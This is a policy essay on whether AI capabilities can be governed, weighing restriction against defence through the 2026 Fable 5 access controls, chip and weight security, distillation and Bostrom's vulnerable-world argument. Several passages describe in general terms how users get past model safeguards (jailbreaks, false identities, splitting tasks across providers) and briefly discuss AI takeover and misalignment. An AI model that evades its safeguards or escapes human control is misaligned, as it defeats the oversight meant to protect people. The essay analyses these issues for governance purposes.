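# Restrict or defend: how judgements about whether AI can be governed shape strategy

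## Governability verdicts and the two families of response

AI governance consists of the laws, international agreements and company practices that shape who can build powerful AI systems and how people use them. Many of its disputes depend on whether people think governments and companies can keep a dangerous ability in a few hands. People who think they can tend to favour limits on computer chips, on the files that hold a trained model, and on access to the model. People who expect the ability to spread anyway tend to focus on preparing for that, for instance through stronger computer security or better tools for defenders.

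The United States government had to act on such a judgement in June 2026. On 9 June the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. A closely related model, Mythos 5, has some of the safeguards lifted. Both are good at finding flaws in software, which helps defenders who want to fix the flaws and attackers who want to exploit them. *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Mozilla had already used an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find 271 vulnerabilities, which it then fixed in a single version of its Firefox browser. A government faced with such a model can limit who gets it, help defenders prepare for attackers who have it too, or do both.

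Within a month, Washington tried several combinations of restriction and defence. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order with strong defensive measures. A legal summary by Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026) lists a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity and wider access to defensive tools for state and local authorities. Developers could choose to show the government their models before release, and Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted that the order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing. Ten days later the government imposed a much harsher restriction. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), a letter ordered the company to suspend access to two of its models for every foreign national, including its own employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for everybody. It understood the reason to be a "jailbreak",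 a way round Fable 5's safeguards, but objected that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws, and that other public models could do the same.

More than 100 security experts asked the government to reverse course in a letter described in Ortutay's *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions* (2026). They wrote that the Mythos models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks", and that Chinese models were only months behind the best American ones. On 26 June the government restored access to Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The same day, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to roughly 20 approved customers at the administration's request, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). Four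 days later the Commerce Department dropped the controls on both Anthropic models. Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks and deal with them, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026).

### What a verdict has to specify

The government could clearly control Fable 5 itself, since one letter took it offline the same day. Controlling the ability to find comparable flaws would be harder if Anthropic and the experts were right that people could already get much of that ability from other models and that Chinese developers would soon have the rest.

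A governability verdict is a judgement on whether rules can in practice limit who builds, holds or uses a given AI capability, and for how long. It always concerns a particular capability, set of actors and period, even if the person making it doesn't name them. "AI can be governed" and "nobody can stop AI" specify none of these, so both are too vague for any official to base a rule on.

The June executive order gives an example of a specified capability. According to the law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, three federal agencies must create a classified process for measuring what models can do in cyber operations, and must set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". It is much easier to judge whether a rule with that threshold would work than to judge a rule about "advanced AI".

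The actor being restricted matters just as much. The directive of 12 June worked on Anthropic's customers because they could reach the model only through Anthropic. It could not stop a foreign laboratory from training its own model. Restrictions may also miss criminals, for a different reason. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, expects attackers to make little use of company-hosted models, since dedicated teams watch for abuse there and block it.

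In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner argues that once somebody has reached a given level of ability, the cost of reproducing it falls steeply. She writes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can typically run on a laptop with a good gaming chip a couple of years later. A restriction could therefore be sound for eighteen months but hopeless for ten years, and a policy that follows the most advanced systems faces a different problem from one that tries to contain a fixed level of ability.

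Whether AI can be governed "in practice" also depends on politics. Technically, the government could have kept Fable 5 offline indefinitely, but it relented after two and a half weeks. Several outlets attributed this to industry criticism and fear of foreign competition, though The Next Web treats that explanation as analysis because officials have not confirmed it. Peter Swire, a former adviser to two administrations, told Stokel-Walker that the episode was comparable to the encryption controls of the 1990s. The United States classed encryption products as munitions and tightly restricted their export, until the Clinton administration loosened many of the controls later in the decade. A verdict that ignores how long a government will tolerate the consequences of its own rule is likely to be too optimistic.

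### What there is to control

Whether a rule can work depends a good deal on which part of the AI supply chain it applies to. Modern AI runs on specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a model's main training run needs tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips, working for weeks or months. Regulators can count them because they are physical goods that somebody has to make, ship, house and power.

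Training adjusts a model to huge numbers of examples until its output becomes useful. The first stage, pre-training, takes most of the computing power. In post-training, developers refine the model for particular tasks, using more human labour and less hardware. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, by the same report's estimate, and few organisations can pay that.

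Training produces a set of weights, the numbers that fix how strongly the parts of the network act on one another. For practical purposes the weights are the model, and because they are data, anyone who copies them gets the model's capability without paying for the training. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of model weights up to December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres might not withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

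Many leading developers keep their weights private and sell hosted access instead. The model runs on machines that the company controls, and users send requests through an app or a programming interface. The company can monitor requests, refuse some of them, choose its customers, or close the service. Every restriction of June 2026 relied on this control, as do the more graded schemes that followed. In October Anthropic merged its programmes for defenders into three tiers of access, as Todd describes in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. OpenAI later released GPT-6 Cyber to vetted defenders only, which O’Shei discusses in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* (2026). Jailbreaks are the weak point, and Anthropic suspects that no company can yet make a model wholly resistant to them.

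The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, run and modify. This greatly benefits researchers and poorer institutions, who can study and adapt systems they could never afford to train. But users can also strip out the safeguards, the developer cannot see what they do, and nobody can recall the copies. A website can take the file down, which stops casual users but does little against someone who has already saved it. If Fable 5 had been open-weight, the letter of 12 June would have achieved almost nothing.

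Distillation means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Because it needs only those outputs, a capability can leak through the service a company set up to contain it, without anyone stealing the model's weights. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a leading one. They add that distillation cannot by itself advance the frontier, since it needs a better model to learn from, but that it can speed up the spread of abilities, even from closed models.

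### Fewer holders, or less harm from each

Restriction is any policy that lowers risk by limiting who can obtain or use a capability. A defensive strategy lowers the harm done by a capability that others already have or will soon have. A crude sum shows how they relate:

expected harm ≈ number of hostile holders × average harm each one does

Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 criminal groups have a hacking tool and each does 10 million dollars of damage with it, for a total of 1 billion. Rules that keep the tool from half of the groups save 500 million. Defences that halve the damage each group can do save the same amount, so the choice depends on which is cheaper and which will last. *Converging Risks* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) uses a finer version of this calculation, in which risk is threat times vulnerability times consequence. In that version, restriction mostly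 reduces threat, while defence reduces vulnerability and consequence.

The sum misleads when a single attack could kill thousands or millions of people, as Toner accepts one might. Halving the number of holders then offers little reassurance, and an average is a poor guide to the risk. The sum also misleads because its two factors depend on each other. When the government took Fable 5 away from potential attackers, it also took it away from defenders, so flaws they would have found remained. Wide release gives more attackers access but also helps defenders find flaws.

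Which effect is larger depends on the offence-defence balance, or whether attackers or defenders gain more from a given capability. Saxe thinks the balance in software can favour defenders because they are more numerous, have more computing power, and can check their code before releasing it. O’Shei is less sure about a scheme that admits only vetted organisations, because it may leave out the volunteers who maintain much open-source software while automated tools expose their mistakes. In biology, Bengio and colleagues cite one study that suggests attackers already have the advantage and that AI may add to it. There is no reason to expect the same balance, or the same verdict on governability, across all of AI.

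### Four older approaches

Lawyers who study new technologies had a vocabulary for this before large language models existed. Marchant and Stevens (2017), in *Resilience*, sort governance tools by whether they act before or after harm, and by whether they let a technology go ahead or hold it back. This gives four categories, and they offer an example of where each should dominate.

| | Permissive | Prohibitive |
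|---|---|---|
| Before harm | Risk analysis: estimate the risk and reduce it to an acceptable level (a new chemical) | Precaution: restrict the technology until someone shows that it is safe (genetic modification of a flu virus) |
| After harm | Resilience: limit the damage and recover (artificial intelligence) | Liability: make whoever caused the harm pay (an accident with a self-driving car) |

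Most restrictions are precautionary. The voluntary testing in the June executive order is closer to risk analysis, but the directive ten days later was blunt precaution. Liability can support either family of response, since a developer who expects to pay for harm has reason both to guard access and to fund defences. But it works badly against a firm with no money, and presumably worse against an anonymous hacker abroad.

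Defensive strategies belong mainly under resilience, though they don't fit the category exactly. For Marchant and Stevens, a resilience measure can be prepared in advance but takes effect only after something has gone wrong, which leaves out preventive work such as Mozilla's 271 repairs. Bengio and colleagues use a definition that suits AI better, in which resilience is the ability of a society's systems to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks and harms. In a cyberattack, that might mean login checks that keep some intruders out, networks that isolate infected machines, offline backups, and incident reports that others can learn from.

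Marchant and Stevens put AI under resilience in 2017 because the danger they had in mind, a future superintelligence, seemed to them diffuse and distant. They proposed early detection and "kill switches". Neither measure holds up well for a model that finds hundreds of flaws in a browser, or for weights that nobody can recall. They themselves say the case for precaution is much stronger when likely harms are serious and irreversible. Their point that a society needs less precaution the more resilient it is has held up better.

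### Who holds which position

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang want nonproliferation, which means restrictions modelled on nuclear controls. Toner summarises their methods as tracking chips, locking down weights and building safeguards into models. Advocates of an international agency want states to enforce similar limits jointly. Toner would delay the spread of a capability temporarily and use that time, which she calls an adaptation buffer, to prepare defences. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, regard AI as "normal technology" and make resilience their overarching approach to catastrophic risk. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, favours defensive acceleration (d/acc), which means speeding up technologies that help defence more than attack and don't concentrate power. Saxe wants the best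 cyber models to be widely available through monitored services, and also wants more American open-weight releases.

Some of these people disagree about where AI is going at least as much as about what rules can do. The Federation of American Scientists distinguishes the "mirage" view that the technology is overhyped, the "normal technology" view, and the "autonomous power" view that today's systems may lead to ones that escape human control. Its recommendations combine the two families of response. It would delay and restrict broad access to capabilities that favour attackers, strengthen the use of AI in defence, and build resilience for when prevention fails. But it does not accept resilience as an excuse for leaving preventable risks alone.

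## How a verdict leads to a strategy, and where the reasoning can fail

Someone who decides that nobody can stop an AI capability from spreading has ruled out one remedy but hasn't yet found another. Getting from there to a defensive strategy takes further claims:

1. Denial fails. No workable rule will keep the capability from hostile actors for long.
2. Defence works. Preparation can hold the harm to a tolerable level even after hostile actors have the capability.
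3. Defence is worth its cost.
4. Therefore governments and companies should put their effort into defence.

Advocates of open models tend to argue at length that denial fails but leave unstated their assumption that defence works. Toner complains that many of them stop after showing that nonproliferation would be draconian and ineffective, which does nothing about the danger. If defence also fails, the failure of denial only means that the danger is harder to deal with.

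In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that defence works. Their best evidence comes from software. Automated tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program vast numbers of odd inputs until something breaks, have for years found flaws at a scale no human could match. Anyone could download these tools, yet they became mainly defensive, partly because defenders have deeper access to the systems they test. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that earlier transitions were rough, and that for a while 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites and search engines. They also expect AI to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. The record therefore suggests that well-funded software makers can catch up eventually, but it gives much less reason to expect that a small hospital will be safe next year.

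The reason denial fails also matters. If it fails because a model's weights are easy to copy, that is no reason to doubt defence. But if it fails because governments are slow and divided, the same weakness will hamper defence, which needs legislation, money and agencies that cooperate. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US federal government isn't well known for competence at such things. Some of the biological measures they recommend are also restrictions, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, so their strategy still requires something to be governable, though not necessarily the AI model.

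The argument for restriction has a similar shape:

1. Denial works. A rule can keep the capability from hostile actors.
2. Denial lasts long enough.
3. Its costs in liberty, concentrated power and lost benefits are acceptable.
4. Therefore governments should restrict the capability.

People who argue for denying access to dangerous AI tend to leave out how long denial lasts and what its downsides are. In the version of the argument Toner sets out, AI will make hugely destructive attacks easier, somebody will attempt them, and society can't reliably prevent them, even though a single success could be catastrophic. The conclusion is that only strict nonproliferation will do. Toner accepts the premises, but they show only that it would be very good if denial worked, not that it does.

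"Long enough" also needs an end point. If a vaccine will be ready in three years, a three-year delay is enough, but if no defence is coming, the restriction has to last forever. Toner reads Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang as wanting to stop the spread indefinitely. When she presses other advocates, many turn out to want something closer to a delay of a year or two in open releases, which she would support. Justifying a permanent restriction takes much stronger evidence than justifying a short delay, so it's unfortunate that both are called nonproliferation.

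The two arguments are compatible, since a government can delay a capability now in order to defend against it later. They also leave out some options, such as threatening to sabotage a rival state's AI project.

### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

Toner's case against long-term nonproliferation rests on a thought experiment in which advances in nuclear technology keep reducing how much uranium a small bomb needs and how enriched it must be. At first, inspectors could cope by watching large stocks of uranium and advanced enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The inspections would become more invasive and less effective every year. Toner thinks AI develops this way, although nuclear technology has not.

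The ability to help a novice hack a power grid or engineer smallpox is a fixed-capability target. It stays equally dangerous while the cost of reproducing it falls. Suppose such a model costs $100 million to build today and the cost drops tenfold each year. A rule that covers every project above $5 million would still cover a new developer after one year, when the cost is $10 million, but not after two, when it is $1 million. To keep up, the regulator would have to lower the threshold tenfold every year, and would soon be inspecting universities and then hobbyists.

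Regulation aimed only at the frontier covers whichever systems are most advanced at the time. Toner says the cost of training the best model is steadily rising, so a regulator can raise the threshold and still have just a few firms to watch.

One person can therefore hold opposite verdicts on the same measure without contradiction, depending on the goal. Toner considers export controls on chips useless for preventing somebody from stacking eight GPUs in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting how many actors can build clusters of hundreds of thousands. Similarly, she doubts that controls built into a chip's firmware would stop terrorists, but thinks that with a lot more technical work they might help the United States and China verify an agreement about advanced AI.

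Some people reply to Toner that the frontier is what matters for misuse too, because whoever has the best model can defend against attacks made with older ones. For example, they might use it to develop a vaccine against a virus that someone engineered with an older model. She accepts that this could work to some extent in some cases. It is probably weakest where defence takes physical work, because someone still has to test, manufacture and distribute the vaccine, and the attacker doesn't have to wait for that.

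### Four combinations of verdicts

Whether a capability is governable and whether people can defend against it are separate questions, so there are four possible combinations. Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), a philosophical paper about technology in general, discusses the bleakest. The table puts some actual positions in their nearest cells, although few people who hold them would state them so flatly.

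| | Defence can keep the harm tolerable | Defence cannot keep the harm tolerable |
|---|---|---|
| **Governable** | Compare costs, or combine the two strategies. The Federation of American Scientists would delay capabilities that favour attackers and also build resilience. | Restrict, even at a high price. This is how Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang see catastrophic misuse. |
| **Not governable** | Defend. Kapoor and Narayanan hold this view of misuse, as does Toner for periods beyond a couple of years. | Neither strategy is enough under present institutions. Bostrom asks what would follow. |

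Toner's place in the table depends on defence succeeding, which she doesn't promise. If AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, alongside economic and geopolitical turmoil, she doesn't think humanity's chances are good. That would put her in the bottom right-hand cell with Bostrom.

### When neither restriction nor defence works

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody knows how to uninvent a technology.

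Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of a nuclear chain reaction. A real bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. But suppose a bomb could be made from a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. Szilard could hardly persuade colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why, and telling them would spread the secret. A government could close the physics departments, but the expelled students would wonder what the danger was, and some would work it out. Scientists abroad would discover it independently. The state could confiscate glass and batteries, but never all of them. Bostrom thinks many cities would be destroyed, and he considers this the optimistic version.

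The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, some such capability will eventually turn up and make devastation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". He means three facts about the present world:

- States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing even the most widely condemned acts.
- No dependable mechanism solves global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake.
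- People's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Devastation here means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

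The more destructive a technology is, the harder it can be to use and still threaten civilisation. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive, but if the same team could make a pathogen that kills billions in that time, civilisation probably wouldn't last more than a few years. Civilisation could also be vulnerable without fanatics, because powerful states might have strong incentives to strike first, or millions of people might each gain from doing a little damage that adds up to a catastrophe. Bostrom also allows for accidents, in which even well-coordinated actors go ahead with a technology because they wrongly believe its benefits outweigh its harms.

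Ordinary restriction fails in the bomb example because the ingredients are everywhere and the idea is easy to rediscover. Even a partly successful restriction might help little. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people willing to commit mass destruction would cut this kind of risk by perhaps 5 or 10 per cent. He reasons that nobody knows how powerful the technology would be. It might let one person kill a million people, a billion, or everybody. Halving the number of attackers saves the world only if the full number could destroy it and half could not. On a scale marked in factors of ten, halving is about a third of a step, so if the uncertainty covers three to six steps, halving changes the outcome in roughly 5 to 10 per cent of cases. The same arithmetic should apply to a control that keeps the weapon from half of those who would use it.

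Defence also has a role in Bostrom's principle of differential technological development, which is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. Following it can be useful even if every possible invention will arrive eventually, because the protection might arrive before the danger. But it can't by itself solve a problem in which attackers keep the advantage however far technology advances.

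He concludes that the world would need far more capacity to govern. It would need policing good enough to intercept almost any individual who starts preparing an act of mass destruction. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software analyses the footage, and officers review anything suspicious. He reckons this would cost about 140 dollars per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output. The world would also need an institution able to stop any state from using the technology destructively. Some dangers would require both, because the fatal attack could begin in a single country that refused to monitor its citizens.

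Bostrom and the advocates of resilience can agree that present institutions couldn't contain a given capability and still draw opposite conclusions, because they disagree about whether defence would work. "Ungovernable" here means ungovernable by present institutions, and Bostrom treats that as a reason to build stronger ones.

He doesn't say that the world should build them, all things considered. He mentions that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and that a captured world government might permanently end political progress, but he expressly leaves the weighing of such harms outside the paper. On restriction, he explains what it would take for denial to work and to last, but leaves open whether the harms would be acceptable.

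The argument also needs a very strong claim about defence, that today's vaccines and protective equipment would fail against an engineered virus and that better ones will stay out of reach for a long time. The second part is necessary because, on Bostrom's own account, a vulnerability closes once affordable protection arrives.

Timing is the weakest part of the proposal. If governments can't agree on who may have an AI model, they seem unlikely to agree to put a camera on every person. Bostrom expects that losing a few cities would change their minds. But he warns that a vulnerability might be used within hours or days of its discovery, so the system would have to exist beforehand. Political will that formed only after such losses would come too late, and he admits that without an undeniable warning it may never form. His compromise is to build the surveillance system early and leave it mostly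 unused, and he accepts that this would make oppression more likely.

His more modest suggestions are easier to defend. They include background checks for staff in some biological laboratories, and having a few closely monitored companies synthesise DNA for everyone instead of selling the machines. These measures would protect against only some black balls, but they would be worth having even if the hypothesis were false.

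### Misuse, takeover and the argument over "normal" technology

The same person can belong in different cells of the table depending on the threat they have in mind. Toner confines her argument for adaptation to misuse, meaning harm that people do with AI. She is much less hopeful that adaptation would help against an AI takeover, in which AI systems escape human control, because societies have a lot of experience with people misusing new tools but none with machines more capable than themselves.

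Timing is another reason for the difference. Preparing for misuse relies on Toner's adaptation buffer, the time before a capability spreads. A takeover could begin before then, with the first system able to attempt it. This makes takeover a frontier problem, and Toner thinks controls are more realistic at the frontier. Two people may therefore agree on every fact about chips and weights and still recommend opposite strategies, because one worries mostly about hackers and the other about takeover.

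In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026), the journalist Derek Thompson accepted that Kapoor and Narayanan's view of AI as a "normal technology" seemed to fit much of the evidence. Growth in the United States was average, unemployment was below 5 per cent, and employment and wages were rising even for radiologists, whose jobs had recently looked vulnerable. He then asked what would follow if that view was wrong and self-improving AI was on its way to superintelligence.

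Kapoor and Narayanan report that Thompson disagrees with them about risk. By their account, he cites cyberattacks, biological threats and dangers that even developers can't foresee as grounds for "extraordinary regulations" that would stop companies from selling products the government considers too dangerous.

They reply that they had made two separate arguments. They expect AI to change the labour market slowly because firms have to build products, reorganise work and deal with regulation. An attacker doesn't have to do any of this. The harm from misuse depends on the offence-defence balance and on how well society prepares, so slow change in the labour market isn't evidence that AI is safe. By the same reasoning, dangerous capabilities don't justify restriction until somebody has compared restriction with defence.

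Kapoor and Narayanan consider an intervention extraordinary if it acts on harms that people anticipate but haven't yet seen, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for those harms, or bypasses normal lawmaking through emergency powers or executive orders. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification must be. They don't reject every control. They treat voluntary testing before release as one of the less extraordinary measures, and they think it could give defenders useful time.

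They are right that Thompson's conclusion needs a premise about defence. But their reply is about misuse, and a reader who fears self-improving AI could accept all of it and still want strict limits on frontier AI. In the original essay, they treated catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its makers never intended, as by far the most speculative of the risks they discussed. Their strategy relies heavily on that judgement, and patching any number of browsers would not confirm it.

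Agreement on strategy can hide disagreement about the reasons for it. The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* attacks Kapoor and Narayanan's view at length but grants that their policy conclusions may be correct. Its reason is nearly the opposite of theirs. It argues that AI is so unlike earlier technologies that the United States can't safely slow its defences while adversaries improve their attacks.

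### Whether the preferred strategy shapes the verdict

People may also reason backwards, from the strategy they prefer to a verdict on whether AI can be governed. Someone who hates the idea of licensing software might easily believe that licensing would fail, and someone who wants to slow AI down might be too ready to believe that controls would work.

Psychologists have found something similar elsewhere. *Solution Aversion* (Campbell and Kay, 2014) reports four studies of whether people doubt a problem because they dislike its usual remedy. It concludes that this partly explained Republicans' scepticism about environmental science, and it reports a comparable effect among liberals on crime. A more recent study is a reason not to rely too heavily on this finding. Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) tested the ten most-cited strategies for climate messages on 13,544 Americans and found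 that their persuasiveness varied little across party lines. This suggests that partisans process such messages more alike than some theories predict, though the study didn't test solution aversion directly.

*Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy* (Hemesath and Tepe, 2025) reports the closest experiment on AI, which was run in Germany. Participants saw small tables of results and were asked which of two procedures did better. In one table, 348 people were satisfied with how clerks had handled their parking permits and 98 weren't. For an AI system, the figures were 202 and 41. The clerks satisfied more people, but the AI satisfied a higher share, 83 per cent against 78. Other participants saw the same numbers with neutral labels.

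When the labels mentioned AI, people's feelings about it affected their arithmetic. In the parking permit case, they were about 20 percentage points more likely than the neutral group to answer correctly if the answer strongly suited their attitude, and over 20 points less likely if it strongly clashed. A similar bias appeared with self-driving cars and with forecasts of whether prisoners would reoffend. Views on whether the state should regulate AI more strictly had a much less consistent effect. They made hardly any difference in the parking permit case, but lowered the share of correct answers by up to 15 points in the prisoner case when the result was unwelcome. The findings on regulation therefore offer only weak support for the idea that a preferred policy distorts judgement. The participants were also judging how well AI performs, not whether rules can contain it.

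Interested parties promote verdicts that suit them. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, at which most of the 21 witnesses represented the technology industry. Leach argues that participants drew on shared narratives about AI to press for particular kinds of governance, and described the alternatives as anything from infeasible to anti-American. Legislators therefore heard judgements about what was feasible mostly from an industry with money at stake, though the witnesses may have been sincere, and even right. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) finds a related habit among people who fear extinction, people who want to accelerate AI, and some academic critics. Each group treats the course of AI as fixed, and then regards only a narrow set of policies as realistic.

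Advocates of restriction can also be drawn to policies and arguments because they are convenient. Kapoor and Narayanan suspect that controls on AI companies appeal partly because a president can impose them alone, whereas resilience needs many agencies to work together. Toner suspects that some campaigners talk about terrorists misusing AI because AI takeover sounds "wacky", and calls misuse a fig leaf for their real concern. If Toner is right, opponents who rebut the misuse argument are spending effort on one that these campaigners don't much depend on.

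Believing a verdict can also help make it true. In *An easy coordination problem?*, Katja Grace (2026), who writes for AI Impacts, doubts the common view that coordinating to stop building more dangerous AI is extremely hard. Grace points out that Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei all say AI poses a huge risk, and asks what would prevent them from agreeing to pause and then seeking China's cooperation. The post is mostly questions, and it doesn't show that such an agreement would hold. But if only a handful of people have to agree, their belief that agreement is impossible is itself one of the obstacles. Thousands of anonymous hackers, by contrast, will go on using a downloaded model whatever anyone believes about governing it.

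## Controls on chips, model weights and access

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose ways to keep dangerous AI away from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. They don't expect to keep it from China, and would deter great powers mainly by threatening sabotage. American chip controls, by contrast, are aimed mostly at China. The two aims should be judged separately, because a rule that barely slows a government might still stop a small group.

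A rogue group could train a dangerous model itself, obtain someone else's weights, or misuse a model that a company hosts. The programme addresses these routes through compute security, information security and AI security, respectively.

### Compute security

The aim of licensing chip sales is to know where every high-end AI chip is. Sellers would apply for a licence from an agency such as the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the US Commerce Department. The application would name the chips, the recipient and any planned transfers. Firms with a good record might not have to apply if they reported every resale or move.

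Inspectors would then visit data centres and check the chips against the records. Between visits, tamper-evident cameras could confirm that the chips were still there, and satellite images could reveal undeclared data centres. Officials would also verify that obsolete chips had been scrapped, so that they weren't resold. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a facility in Singapore that buys chips under a valid licence and then illegally reroutes them to China. Inspectors would find fewer chips than the records list, and the firm could face fines, criminal charges or a ban on future shipments.

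The chips themselves could help enforce these controls. A chip can estimate its position by timing signals from several known places, because a signal can't travel faster than light and a short delay proves that the chip is nearby. The method is accurate to tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to identify the country. Firmware, the code closest to the hardware, could shut down a chip that had crossed a forbidden border. It could also require the chip to receive new cryptographic permission at intervals, or let it connect only to approved chips, which would make it hard to assemble a secret cluster. Hendrycks and colleagues think existing security functions on chips such as Nvidia's H100 could support much of this without a redesign. They claim that fewer smuggled chips would work, but not that every smuggled chip would be disabled.

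Some ways around chip controls are legal or nearly so. The Commerce Department issued guidance to close a gap that may have let Chinese AI companies obtain advanced American chips through overseas subsidiaries, according to The Business Standard's *Did China Exploit a Major US AI Chip Loophole?* Existing data centres can keep operating, and experts still worry about front companies. A chip's location also reveals little about who is using it over the internet.

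### Information security

AI companies would handle most of the protection of model weights and unpublished research ideas. They would let very few employees access the weights, require several proofs of identity at login, and watch for insiders who might leak. They might also announce, truthfully or not, that their weights contained hidden backdoors, to make thieves wary of using them. Governments would require companies to test their defences, would share intelligence about hackers, and would change the law so that companies could vet staff more thoroughly.

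Hackers could steal model weights, a foreign government could pressure a researcher during a visit home, or an employee could publish the weights because he believes everyone should have them. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the best intelligence services would probably still get through. Keeping them out could take years and would mean removing many foreign researchers, and Chinese nationals alone make up a double-digit percentage of the researchers at most American AI companies. The programme is therefore meant only to stop terrorists and ideological leakers.

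The largest gap in controls on model weights is that developers can lawfully publish them. Hendrycks and colleagues want an international agreement against releasing the weights of models above certain levels of ability, such as that of an expert virologist. This is the only part of their programme that deals directly with open-weight models, and it depends on every country with a capable developer joining.

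### AI security

Once a company offers a hosted model to the public, it has to stop customers from misusing it. Developers can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and add "circuit breakers" that interrupt it when its internal activity suggests weapons work. Know-your-customer checks would let a verified virologist get answers that an anonymous new user could not.

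Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to test these safeguards, partly because much knowledge about weapons of mass destruction is classified. They would not require a licence to develop AI, since good practice changes every year and most agencies lack the expertise to keep up. Instead, they want the law to presume developers partly liable if misuse of their systems causes great harm, which would give developers a reason to keep improving.

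Users can get past access controls by jailbreaking the model, lying about who they are, or abusing access they obtained honestly. Hendrycks and colleagues report that some systems have withstood tens of thousands of attempts before one succeeded. In their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan see a deeper difficulty, which is that a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for marketing or phishing. The attacker's own software combines the harmless-looking steps outside the model. Identity checks and monitoring across many requests can restore some of the missing context, but an attacker can also split the steps among several companies.

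### Distillation as a leak

Distillation bypasses many of these controls at once, because a rival developer only has to send a hosted model many questions and train on the answers. The questions can be ordinary coding or reasoning tasks, so a filter for dangerous subjects won't flag them. The rival may also need far fewer chips, because the hosted model's developer has already done the most compute-intensive training.

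On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale" and recommended countermeasures to American firms. Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026) gives the accusation and the Chinese reply in translation. The two governments had already argued about Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July. China's commerce ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models but argued that distillation was widespread in both countries, according to a summary accompanying CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*.

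How much of Kimi K3's ability came from American models is disputed. Developers can slow distillation by verifying customers and limiting how much each can query a model, but any service good enough to sell will produce answers that another model can usefully be trained on. Because distillation requires a more capable model to learn from, it does more to undermine the goal of keeping rivals below a fixed level of capability than the goal of keeping them behind the frontier.

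### Chips and enriched uranium

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced chips as they treat enriched uranium. Both are physical, very hard to make and essential to the final product. Chips are in some ways easier to control, because engineers can design them to report their location, and a smuggled stock loses value as better chips come out.

Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that more computing power makes a better model, just as more fissile material makes a bigger explosion. They report a correlation of over 95 per cent between the computing power used to train a model and its performance on standard benchmarks. In their chart, the correlation is 96.5 per cent for models trained with roughly 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> operations. They conclude that limits on computing power substantially limit what rogue actors can do.

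The correlation is good evidence that the developer with the most computing power will tend to have the best model. It is much weaker evidence that a group without many chips can't reach a given dangerous ability. Suppose that training a model with that ability takes 10<sup>25</sup> operations today, and that better methods then let everyone train equally good models with a tenth of the computing power. The biggest training runs would still produce the best models, so the correlation would be as high as before. But the dangerous ability would take only 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and many more groups could reach it. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb hasn't fallen like this, which was the point of Toner's thought experiment.

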